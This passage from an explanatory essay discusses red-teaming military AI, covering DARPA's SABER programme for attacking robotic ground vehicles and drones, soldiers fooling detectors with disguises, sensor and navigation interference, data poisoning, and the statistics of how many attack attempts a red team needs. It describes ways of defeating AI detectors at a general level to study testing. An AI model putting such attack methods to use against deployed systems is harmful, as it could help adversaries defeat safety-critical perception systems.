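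The SABER programme is supposed to build a red team, a group that attacks a system as an enemy would to find its weaknesses. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, described the plan in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. After four months of preparation, the red team would spend nine months attacking robotic ground vehicles, then repeat the exercises with drones. Bastian thinks earlier work focused too much on the AI model, even though an enemy could also interfere with sensors, data links or the surroundings.

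The red team will have to consider several sensors, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). DARPA will also vary how much the team knows about the system. Suppose a fully informed team cuts a detector's catch rate to 40 per cent, while a team with no inside information cuts it to 75 per cent. The army could then estimate how much secrecy protects it and how much it would lose if the enemy captured a drone.

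There seem to be no published results from SABER. In early 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for the programme, so the 24 months of work may run into 2028. DARPA may also keep the results secret, since a list of successful attacks would help an enemy.

### Testing against people who fight back

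Armies have long tested equipment by having some of their own soldiers play the enemy. The testers can then calculate a detector's true catch rate, which an army at war can't do. The Marines who hid from DARPA's detector under a cardboard box were playing the enemy in this way.

Few public accounts of military AI tests describe anyone trying to deceive the machines. In late 2023, Australian scientists used electronic warfare, electro-optical systems and interference with navigation to simulate attacks on British and American robotic vehicles. *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) quotes a Pentagon official who called this "rigorous red teaming" but gave no results. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a demonstration at Fort Knox in which four robotic vehicles searched for simulated threats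 and found targets by themselves, with a person approving each shot. Nobody is reported to have tried to hide from the vehicles or fool their sensors, so the demonstration shows little about how they would cope with an enemy who did.

Even a good trial can miss a disguise that would work. Suppose a red team tries 20 different disguises and the detector finds the tank every time. If the enemy's disguises came from the same range of ideas, the army could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 14 per cent of them would work. But this calculation again relies on the i.i.d. assumption, this time about disguises. The enemy may think of disguises that the red team never would, and once he finds one that works, he can use it on every tank.

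An enemy also has longer to look for a weakness than a red team does. If one idea in 50 would beat the detector, a red team that tries 20 has about a 33 per cent chance of finding one that works, while an enemy who tries 200 during a war has about a 98 per cent chance. A red team may also be more cautious, because its members have to follow safety rules, go home when the exercise ends and perhaps work with the people whose system they are trying to beat.

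An army can make up for some of this by hiring outsiders, giving them plenty of time and paying them for each success. It should also keep one red team away from the developers until the end, because a team's attempts are no longer a fair test once developers have trained a detector on that team's tricks. Similarly, after KataGo was trained against its old adversaries, it beat them but usually lost to a new one when KataGo searched only briefly.
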